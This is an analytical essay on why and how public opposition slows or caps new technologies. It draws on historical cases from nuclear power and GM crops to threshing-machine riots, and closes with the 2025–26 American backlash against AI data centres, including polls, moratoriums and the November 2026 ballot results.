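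Mokyr applies Olson's reasoning to technology and adds that people who lose from a technology will try to change who decides whether to adopt it. A society can leave the choice to the market, give it to a body such as a parliament, court or regulator, or put it to a vote. If a technology gives 40% of people $1,000 each and costs the other 60% $100 each, a market will adopt it because it weights people by what they spend. A referendum of self-interested voters will reject it because every vote counts equally.

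Public resistance slowed the spread of fluoride in American drinking water. The United States began adding it in 1945, and by 1992 it reached 62% of people on public supplies. The share was generally lower in western states, where voters often decided by referendum. It was 16% in California and 2% in Nevada. These states may also have had more voters who distrusted government, so referendums may not explain the whole difference. The national share later passed 70%, so 62% was not a permanent ceiling.

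Resistance also depends on what people stand to lose. Mokyr found few cases in which owners of old machines fought new ones. Owners have less reason to resist because they can sell up and invest in the replacement. Mill owners in Lancashire lost the value of their river sites when steam arrived, but many bought steam engines. Skilled workers can't sell their skills and buy new ones, and retraining benefits them less the closer they are to retirement. The winners could in theory compensate them, but it is hard to identify everyone who has lost and to measure how much.

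### Loss, dread and warning

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation at Harvard, studied nearly 600 years of such disputes, over products from margarine to recorded music. In The Conversation's interview *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, he says that people resist technologies mainly because they perceive a loss, not merely because the technologies are new or the people are ignorant. Juma (2016), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, argues that debates about health, morals or the environment often conceal economic worries. Tension rises when people think that a technology's benefits will go to a small part of society.

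This is nearly the reverse of Olson's situation, in which the losses are concentrated and the benefits spread thinly. Olson's explanation fits a profession that quietly lobbies for a licensing rule, while Juma's fits a broad public that resents a few rich companies. AI could face both kinds of opposition at once. Almost any opponent can be said to fear some loss, so Juma's theory predicts little unless somebody measures the perceived losses before the conflict begins.

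From the late 1970s onwards, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues studied what makes a risk frightening by asking people to rate dozens of hazards. Experts' ratings largely followed the expected number of deaths, while the public's depended more on dread, a cluster of qualities that includes lack of control, involuntary exposure and the possibility of catastrophe. Unfamiliar and delayed harms also worried the public. On this view, quoting a low death rate will not reassure people who object to having had no say.

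*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) asks why events that experts consider minor can have large social and economic effects. It argues that news reports, institutions and people's existing fears can make a risk seem larger or smaller. An accident that hurts nobody may still lead to new rules and cancelled orders if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control.

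Bauer's comparison of three technologies broadly supports Slovic. Resistance was strongest against nuclear power, which carries a small chance of disaster, and weakest against information technology, which often caused minor harm such as strained wrists. But nuclear power was also expensive, concentrated at a few sites and closely tied to the state, and it gave the public a yes-or-no choice. People could decide for themselves how much to use a computer, which left them with less to organise against. Three technologies are too few to separate these explanations. AI combines both patterns, since people can choose whether to use a chatbot, while a data centre is a large local project that a council can refuse.

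Bauer compares resistance to acute pain, which warns that something is wrong, draws attention to it and prompts a change of behaviour. Opponents may notice a danger that designers missed, and a safer product may then spread further than the original would have. In the model, an early conflict that removes the cause of the opposition lowers b and raises the eventual ceiling. The analogy is a useful reminder that delay is not always a loss. Asbestos, for example, deserved more resistance than it met. However, pain can persist after an injury has healed, and the analogy gives no way to tell a true alarm from a false one. Bauer calls the idea speculative in *Towards a functional analysis of resistance* (1995).

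### Competition as a counterforce

A firm that gives up a useful technology risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and a country that bans it may lose industry or military power. Mokyr considers free trade and an open economy the best guarantees that a country will use the best available methods. Holmes and Schmitz, in *Resistance to technology and trade between areas*, use the same idea to explain why the American construction industry kept blocking new methods while dairy farmers failed to block bST, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Milk is easy to transport, so farmers who refuse a cheaper method face competition from areas that accept it. Builders face less competition from other areas because houses have to be built on site.

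A single government can't easily stop AI training, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. It can restrict use within its borders much more effectively, because hospitals and schools must follow local rules wherever the model came from. If its market is large, it can also influence foreign developers by setting conditions for selling there.

If the leading AI company pauses and its nearest rival continues at its old pace, progress in the most capable models is delayed by the length of the pause or the leader's head start, whichever is shorter. A year's pause by a company with a three-month lead would cause a three-month delay. The delay could be longer if rivals depend on copying the leader, and shorter if the leader's researchers or customers move to a rival.

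Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how small these margins are when he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By the rule above, even a three-year halt in the United States alone would delay the frontier by no more than about a year. Amodei chose to delay out of caution, not because of public backlash, but companies forced to pause by law would face the same competition.

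Lifland (2026) thinks safety requires a slowdown of many years, and concludes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would probably need an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. They disagree partly about whether rivals would stop if the leader did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might each prefer that everybody slow down, but don't want to do so alone.

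Competition weakens resistance only while rivals want to continue. If the same accident frightens the public in every major country, governments may restrict the technology together, and a firm that stops loses much less. Rivals may also depend on the same few suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced AI chips, so a restriction there would affect companies in many countries at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training. Because the two governments don't trust each other, much of the proposal covers how each could verify the other's compliance.

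## What happened to technologies that met strong opposition

Opponents of nuclear power, genetically modified crops, supersonic airliners, labour-saving machines and human cloning have succeeded to very different degrees. Most of these technologies also had problems of cost or demand, so a flat or falling curve does not by itself show that the opposition worked. Better evidence comes from comparisons with places where the same technology met weaker opposition, and with the years before the opposition grew strong.

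### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities ordered 129 reactors in the four years to 1974, only 13 in the next four, and then none for decades. The counts below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–65 | 29 | 0 |
| 1966–70 | 88 | 0 |
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 |
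| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 |

Orders for new American nuclear reactors collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. In the four years before the accident, cancellations exceeded new orders by 24. Hultman and Koomey (2013) note that 40% of all cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. People often blame the accident for halting the growth of the American fleet, as Poberejsky and Gex (2024) do in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. It may explain why orders never recovered.

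Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of the collapse. American electricity generation had doubled in the ten years to 1973, to about 1,860 terawatt-hours, and utilities ordered reactors on the assumption that it would double again in the next ten. After the oil shock, generation grew by only about 2% a year and reached 2,310 terawatt-hours in 1983. That was some 1,400 terawatt-hours less than utilities had assumed, a gap equal to the yearly output of nearly 300 one-gigawatt reactors at the performance of the time, more than American utilities had ever ordered. Inflation also made borrowing hard. By September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost*. They also cancelled coal-fired plants in those years, although coal met much less protest.

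Opposition to nuclear power was growing at the same time. In 1971 a federal court ordered regulators to review each plant's environmental effects, which delayed licences. But most of the public was not yet hostile, and in 1976 voters in seven states rejected measures to restrict nuclear power. The Office of Technology Assessment told Congress in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) that no utility would seriously consider a new reactor. It blamed a combination of uncertain demand, high capital costs, operating problems, tighter regulation and public opposition. It also criticised the industry for committing to large reactors before finishing any.

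### Did regulation make reactors expensive?

Regulation and protest can hold back a technology by raising its cost. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for some plants completed after Three Mile Island.

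Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose much less outside the United States and in some periods fell, and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. In *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, a summary published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, the team blames the American increases on the delays that followed the Three Mile Island accident, when about a third of the American fleet was under construction.

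Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, and that it ignores problems with the French data. The first objection is easy to quantify. If a builder spends evenly over T years and pays interest at rate i, the bill on completion is the overnight cost multiplied by

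(e^(i·T) − 1)/(i·T)

At 8%, interest during construction adds 18% to the cost of a plant that takes four years to build and 84% to one that takes fourteen. Ten years of delay therefore raise the final bill by more than half, even if the plant needs no extra concrete or labour. Overnight costs leave out that increase, so they make a country with slow construction look cheaper than it was. But interest can't explain a tenfold rise in costs that already exclude it, so the contrast between the United States and other countries still holds. The claim that nuclear costs have no inherent tendency to rise is less secure.

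Regulation was only part of the reason American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. In a 2020 study of 50 years of construction data, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, MIT News reported. This is the opposite of what Wright's law predicts. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules account for only part of that increase.

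Regulation and opposition probably made nuclear power, already a bad investment, worse, and then helped to keep utilities away. Construction could take decades. According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, one Tennessee reactor started up in 2016, 43 years after work on it began. As a result, the number of reactors in the United States peaked lower than it otherwise would have, at 112 in 1990. By 2002 the country had eight fewer reactors, but they generated 35% more electricity than in 1990 because operators kept them running for more of the year.

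The ceiling on a technology's growth may also rise again. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its output so that the owner would restart it.

### France and Germany

France had large protests against nuclear power in the 1970s, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died. Its nuclear industry, then small, still grew to supply about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990. The government had decided on the expansion in 1974, after the oil price quadrupled, and France had little coal or gas to use instead. A single state-owned utility built the plants, and local opponents had few ways to block them. The expansion ended at saturation, when France had more nuclear capacity than it needed.

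AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows that construction costs rose in France too, but less than in the United States. The comparison suggests that a determined government can override opposition and avoid the worst of the cost increases. It doesn't establish that overriding opposition kept costs down, because France also differed from the United States in its politics, its fuel supplies and the way it organised construction.

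The slowdown also affected more than one country. Using data from seven countries, Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs went from falling to rising and accelerating construction stalled in the late 1960s and 1970s. The shared timing suggests a common cause, but the oil shock, inflation and an international protest movement all fit that timing.

Germany is the clearest case of reversal. In early 2011 it had 17 reactors, which had supplied 22% of its electricity the year before. A 2002 law had provided for closing them, but a new government extended their lives in 2010. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the same government shut eight reactors almost immediately and set dates for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. Cost is a poor explanation for the closures, because the plants were already built and their owners wanted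 to keep running them. The companies sued, and the state paid them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

The world generated about as much nuclear electricity in 2024 as in 2006, although total electricity generation had grown by some 60%. That plateau is the net result of cancelled plants in some countries, closures in others and rapid construction in China.

### Genetically modified crops

Farmers first planted genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops resist insects or survive a weedkiller. The European Union approved an insect-resistant maize for cultivation in 1998, but that October it stopped approving new GM products, an informal moratorium that lasted until 2004. It then resumed approving imports, but the maize approved in 1998 is still the only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially. At its peak in 2013, it covered about 0.15% of the EU's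 arable land (about 150,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain). In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban the cultivation of even approved GM crops, and more than half did.

Elsewhere the area planted with GM crops kept growing, from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 28 million in 1998, 81 million in 2004 and 190 million in 2019, about an eighth of the world's cropland. Growth had slowed to between 1 and 2% a year by the late 2010s, so the curve looks like an S-curve. The slowdown came partly from saturation, since over 90% of American maize, soybeans and cotton was already GM, and partly from the countries that kept the crops out.

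In Romania, at least, it was the law rather than farmers' preferences that limited GM crops. Romanian farmers grew more than 130,000 hectares of GM soybeans in 2006, then had to stop when the country joined the EU in 2007, because EU law did not permit that crop. The evidence is less clear elsewhere in Europe, where farmers may not have wanted GM crops. They have fewer of the pests that GM maize resists, and many could sell ordinary grain at a premium. But Spanish farmers, who do have the pest, planted the GM variety on about a third of their maize land.

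Shoppers had no reason to defend GM food. The early crops saved farmers money, but the food was not noticeably cheaper or tastier, and ordinary food was on the same shelf. Trust in food regulators had also collapsed after the British government admitted in 1996 that people could catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef. When campaigners pressured supermarkets, the shops lost little by removing GM ingredients.

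Europe still imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it genetically modified (GM), to feed animals. The opposition limited the growing of GM crops in Europe and moved some of the production to Brazil, Argentina and the United States. It also delayed crops meant for poorer countries. Researchers announced Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, in 2000. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it, but a Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024.

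### Supersonic passenger flight

In 1963 President Kennedy announced a programme to build an American supersonic airliner. The obvious problem was the sonic boom, the sound of the aircraft's shock wave reaching the ground. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City to produce 1,253 booms in six months, and by the end about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Opponents organised, and economists doubted the aircraft would make money. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, after the government had spent about $1 billion. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

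Britain and France kept going with Concorde. Airlines had taken options on more than 70, but only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' national carriers, which flew them from 1976 to 2003. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people and hastened the fleet's retirement, though by then the planes were old and had no successor.

The ban removed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which made the market much smaller. But Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, three months before the ban took effect and before the oil shock. They may have expected the ban, which the FAA had proposed in 1970. They also knew that the plane would carry only about 100 passengers and burn three to four times as much fuel per passenger as the new Boeing 747.

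Soviet citizens could not campaign against noise, but their country's supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, still saw little use. It flew over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but it was unreliable and extremely expensive to run, and Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978 after 55 passenger flights. Opposition ended the American programme and limited how widely Concorde could be used, but supersonic airliners would probably have remained rare without that opposition.

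The United States is now testing this conclusion. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban and replace it with a noise limit. Boom, an American start-up, had broken the sound barrier with a small test aircraft that January and hopes to carry passengers around the end of the decade. Once the ban is gone, airlines should start to buy supersonic aircraft if it was the main obstacle, but few will if the main obstacle was fuel and fares.

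### Machine-breakers

The Luddites are the most famous opponents of technology, but they are often a poor example of opposition to it. From 1811 they destroyed about 1,000 of the 25,000 stocking frames in the English Midlands. Most of the frames were not new. Hobsbawm (1952) argues in *The machine breakers* that the knitters smashed them to pressure employers over wages when they had no legal unions. In Yorkshire, by contrast, skilled workers called croppers attacked shearing frames that threatened their trade.

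*Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) reports that the government sent 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking a capital crime, and that the courts hanged more than thirty people. The croppers gained very little time. By the 1820s few of them could find work in the woollen industry (Spartacus Educational, *Cloth Dressers*).

Earlier attacks had been more successful. After riots in Wiltshire between 1799 and 1802, a machine for raising the nap on cloth did not return there until after 1815. In Leicester, an attack in 1787 seems to have kept out mechanical spinning for a generation. These successes were local, and the West Country's woollen industry was losing ground to Yorkshire. Horn thinks machine-breaking had a greater effect in France, where the Revolution made owners fear for more than their machines, while English manufacturers could rely on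 the state to protect them.

Threshing machines met the most effective resistance in England. Separating grain from husks by hand had supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and the machines made each worker five to ten times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying them. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties, often accompanied by threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year.

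Bad harvests, lost common land and news of revolution abroad also caused unrest, so historians have disagreed about how much the machines mattered. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched old newspapers and farm surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

That comparison may mislead, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were worth using only on wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. They also had fewer riots in 1830, but not in earlier years. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each extra recorded machine caused about 6.5 more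 riots.

This figure is 17 or 18 times as large as the one from the simple comparison, and it is too large to take literally. Most of the machines don't appear in adverts. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, only 36 had an advert for one. If about one machine in nine appears in the records everywhere, each actual machine added around 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect when the average parish had 0.3.

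Machines led to fewer riots where workers could find other work nearby. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, the association between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the other half.

The rioters did slow the technology. Horn reports that threshing machines did not return to most of southern England in similar numbers for at least a generation. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), a discussion-paper version of the same study, found that a parish at an average distance from the machine-breaking adopted 42% more labour-saving machines between 1832 and 1853 than a parish where it had occurred. The published article leaves this result out. The result also relies on adverts, and a farmer whose neighbours had burned ricks might buy a machine without advertising it.

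Farmers themselves were lukewarm about threshing machines. They paid local taxes to support unemployed labourers, so a machine that put men out of work saved them less than it seemed to. Hobsbawm quotes a report from Wiltshire that farmers had put their machines outside for the crowd to destroy, and he concedes that nobody can say how much of the delay labourers caused and how much their employers did. The delay was temporary, and steam-powered threshing spread widely in the second half of the century.

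### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal. Many governments soon banned human reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it. Thirty years after Dolly, there is no credible evidence that anybody has cloned a person.

At first, people gave up little by not cloning humans. Dolly the sheep was the only success from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died young or had defects. Few people want a clone, and couples who cannot conceive have other options. But Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2017, so biology alone no longer rules out human cloning. Doctors who tried it would risk losing their licences, and in many countries going to prison, to serve a small number of customers.

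Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier from 2012. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to go ahead with such editing until questions of safety and public consent were settled. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Chinese guidelines already prohibited such work, and a court sentenced He to three years in prison.

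A small team with ordinary laboratory equipment broke the norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos, and the authorities learned of it only afterwards. But no wave of imitators followed, and a 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the procedure. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have doctors screen several embryos and choose a healthy one, so few couples need editing. In 2025, however, American start-ups began to raise money for research on embryo editing. Restraint has so far kept use close to zero, but it may last only until the technique is safe enough to sell.

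### Technologies that spread anyway

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) raised many of the same objections as cloning. Religious leaders and some prominent scientists condemned it, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the research in 1971. The first IVF birth, in 1978, showed infertile couples that the procedure could produce a healthy baby. Clinics opened around the world, and more than ten million children have since been born through IVF. The main differences from cloning seem to be strong demand from couples with no close alternative and a first result that went well.

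Margarine faced better-organised opposition. American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax it in 1886 and to tax yellow-coloured margarine much more heavily in 1902. Many states banned yellow margarine. Shoppers bought white margarine and mixed in the colour at home. Congress repealed the taxes in 1950, and Americans were eating more margarine than butter by the end of the decade. Yet margarine's gains on butter were among the substitutions that Fisher and Pry fitted with a logistic curve, so growth can follow a smooth curve even during more than sixty years of political resistance.

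Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, spread in some places and was stopped in others. France banned it in 2011 and New York State did so in 2014, while England suspended it in 2019. In Texas and North Dakota, landowners who held the mineral rights earned royalties from each well, and output rose sharply. New York's ban had little effect on total American output, which has reached record levels.

### How the choice of cases misleads

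These examples are a bad sample because they are famous. Suppose that 100 technologies met strong opposition and that opponents permanently capped ten of them. If writers remember all ten, but only the ten most dramatic of the 90 that spread, half of the remembered technologies were capped. A reader would then put the opponents' chance of success at 50% when it is 10%. The bias can also run the other way, because nobody counts a technology among the opponents' successes if they stopped it before it had a name or a product.

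AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* deliberately collects cases of successful restraint, in which somebody could have gained substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Researchers find candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking around. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint can work, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds.

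AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the project has investigated. The first is nuclear power in some countries, with an estimated forgone value of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The second is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, with an estimated forgone value of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The third is vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which it estimates could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives from Covid-19. It lists genetically modified crops, fracking and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that the project has not yet studied.

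The list is good evidence that societies sometimes reject very valuable technologies. But most of that value would have gone to the public. A vaccine company that ran a risky trial would have earned a small part of the trillions at stake and taken most of the blame for any death, so its temptation was much smaller. American nuclear power fits the definition only in part, since many utilities cancelled reactors to save money.

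### What the lasting caps had in common

The table compares ten cases. The first five ended in a cap or reversal that has lasted, and the other five in a delay or in widespread use. "Substitute" means an alternative that buyers could get at a similar cost, and "accident" means a prominent accident before the main decision.

| Case | Outcome | Few large sites | Permit needed | Substitute | Accident | Weak demand |
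|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Lower ceiling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| German nuclear power | Reversal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GM crops in the EU | Lower ceiling, relocation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supersonic airliners | Lower ceiling, then reversal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Near zero so far | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
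| French nuclear power | Spread until saturation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Threshing machines | Delay | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| IVF | Spread | No | No | No | No | No |
| Margarine in the US | Slower growth | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fracking in the US | Spread | No | Yes | No | No | No |

In all five cases of a lasting cap, a substitute was available at a similar cost, which was true of only one other case. People give up a technology more readily when they lose little by doing without it. All five technologies also depended on permits, as did two of the others. A permit gives opponents a single decision to fight over, and officials can refuse it by doing nothing, as the EU did for years. Demand was weak in four of the five capped cases and in one of the others.

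Whether a technology depended on a few large sites mattered less than one might expect. Reactors and airports are easy to find and picket, but European governments kept GM seed off millions of separate farms, and doctors in thousands of clinics have held back from cloning. A prominent accident came before the main decision in only one of the ten cases, Germany, where Fukushima led the government to reverse its nuclear policy. One case is too few to show whether accidents usually lead to lasting caps. France kept building reactors after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and American reactor orders had collapsed before either accident.

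If the ten cases were a random sample and the features made no difference, the split for substitutes would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For permits and weak demand, the figure is 8 to 10%. These figures overstate the evidence, because the cases are not random, three of them are the same technology, and anyone filling in such a table already knows how each case turned out. Testing five features also makes it more likely that at least one will match the outcomes by chance. Two of the features overlap as well, since demand for a technology is usually weak when a good substitute exists.

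Timing may matter as much as any feature in the table. Opponents stopped the American supersonic airliner, European GM crops and cloning before many people relied on them. Only in the German nuclear case, of the five, did a government shut down a large working industry, and that took more than twenty years from the first phase-out law to the last closure.

A technology may also withstand opposition better if it brings benefits quickly. In the discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that regulators would find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than they did for nuclear power, because a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Margarine and IVF also benefited their users quickly, while an American utility that ordered a reactor in 1973 might have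 waited until the late 1980s to sell any electricity from it, by which time its customers had learned to use less.

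## The backlash against AI in 2025 and 2026

Opposition to AI in the United States grew from scattered local protests in 2025 into an issue in the national elections of November 2026. Critics worry about jobs, safety and the power of large technology companies, but they have put most of their organised effort into fighting data centres. A data centre needs land, water, electricity and permits, so residents can argue against it at a council meeting. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, suggests that people see data centres as the physical form of an industry they trust less and less.

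### Opinion and use

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of the American adults surveyed said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Slightly under half thought it highly important to compete with China, which is President Trump's stated reason for opposing a slowdown.

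Other polls found similar unease. In a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, cited by Our World in Data, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI* (Minevich, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which pessimists about AI's effect on society outnumbered optimists more than two to one. None of these questions mentions what people would have to give up if AI were slowed down. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still object to losing a tool they use at work.

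Questions about data centres are closer to a decision that people may face. In March 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. The University of Texas asked 1,200 registered voters in the state about a data centre in their own community between 5 and 13 August. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that 57% were opposed, 30% were in favour and 14% didn't know. About two-thirds of those with an opinion were opposed, so Texans resembled other Americans even though their state is at the centre of the building boom. In Ohio, 71% favoured a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

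Use of AI kept growing during the backlash. The share of American firms using it rose from about 17% to 25% in the year to autumn 2026. This is consistent with the polls, since some people use AI because their employer expects it. Those who like it can still vote against a nearby data centre, because a chatbot works just as well from a site in another state, so growing use gives developers fewer local allies than one might expect.

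### The campaign against data centres

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks opposition to American data centres. In the first three months of 2026, developers delayed or cancelled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion, according to its count, which Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Data center hate is snowballing*. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period.

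The $130 billion includes both blocked and delayed projects, and a delayed project may open only a few months late. Data Center Watch's first report gave separate figures for the two, finding that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. If blocked projects made up the same share of the total in early 2026, they came to about $37 billion, roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

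Some setbacks had causes other than opposition. Natelli Investments, a developer, withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt site in Wake County, North Carolina, after residents protested and petitioned, but the company blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Data Center Watch also mentions an ageing grid and regulatory compliance. The value of a blocked project overstates the loss if the developer builds it elsewhere.

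By late July 2026, at least 100 local governments had approved a moratorium on data centres, and at least 15 states had considered one, according to Brookings. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support. Maryland's governor proposed rules for data centres but no pause (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

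New York's legislature went further in June, passing a 12-month freeze on data-centre permits. Dalban (2026) noted in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* that this would be the first statewide moratorium if the governor signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order on 14 July. It pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts. Hochul also plans to repeal their sales tax exemptions, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

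The legislature's bill is stricter than the order. Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, reports that the bill was still waiting for Hochul's decision on 2 September and notes that she often leaves controversial bills until late in the year. Even without the bill, the order can hold back permits until July 2027. The order halts $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is equal to little more than 1% of the more than $800 billion that the five largest American builders are investing in 2026.

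Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause on large AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. Their bill has attracted little support, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has also called for a national moratorium.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Curi (2026), in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires*, wrote the next morning that about two dozen restrictive measures appeared to have passed. Two days later, Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reported that 40 of the 41 results had gone against data centres. The later figure is higher mainly because it also includes 13 pro-development measures that voters rejected.

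| Result | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Full bans approved | 5 |
| Partial bans approved | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums approved | 3 |
| Other binding limits approved | 5 |
| Rezonings and other steps towards development rejected | 6 |
| Non-binding votes against data centres | 9 |
| Proposed review of developments rejected (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Voters had also favoured limits in all six of the year's earlier measures. A town's ban covers only that town, however, and the places that voted are not a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a developer has plans or opponents have already organised. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

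The Texas governor's race affects far more capacity. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate moratorium on new data-centre permits, defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. She wants the moratorium to last until the legislature passes laws that end subsidies, protect households from higher power and water bills, and give communities a say in where data centres go.

Data centres were probably only part of the reason for Hinojosa's victory. Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats in an election that, for many voters, was about the cost of living. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but voters can call several issues major. Newsweek found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose than those who opposed them, but Republicans did badly in general, and the comparison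 doesn't separate the issue from party. Abbott had also already imposed a freeze, so Texans weren't choosing between a freeze and no freeze.

### What Texas has done since

Abbott had courted the industry for years. In 2015 he signed a law that exempts large data centres from sales tax for 20 years. As rural opposition grew in the summer of 2026, he called for an end to the tax break, and in August he paused approvals to power up large new sites. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until they had completed audits of their power and water use. Campaigners then found that the regulator's automated system was still approving some construction permits, and the regulator suspended 17 of those permits.

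Hinojosa had predicted that Abbott would lift the freeze right after the election. Abbott's office lifted it on 13 November, ten days after he lost, and the regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The permit freeze had lasted 53 days. The stated reason for lifting it was that the state's grid operator had finished collecting information. The operator had received answers for 433 of 465 large power users, but it doesn't plan to publish its findings until 10 December.

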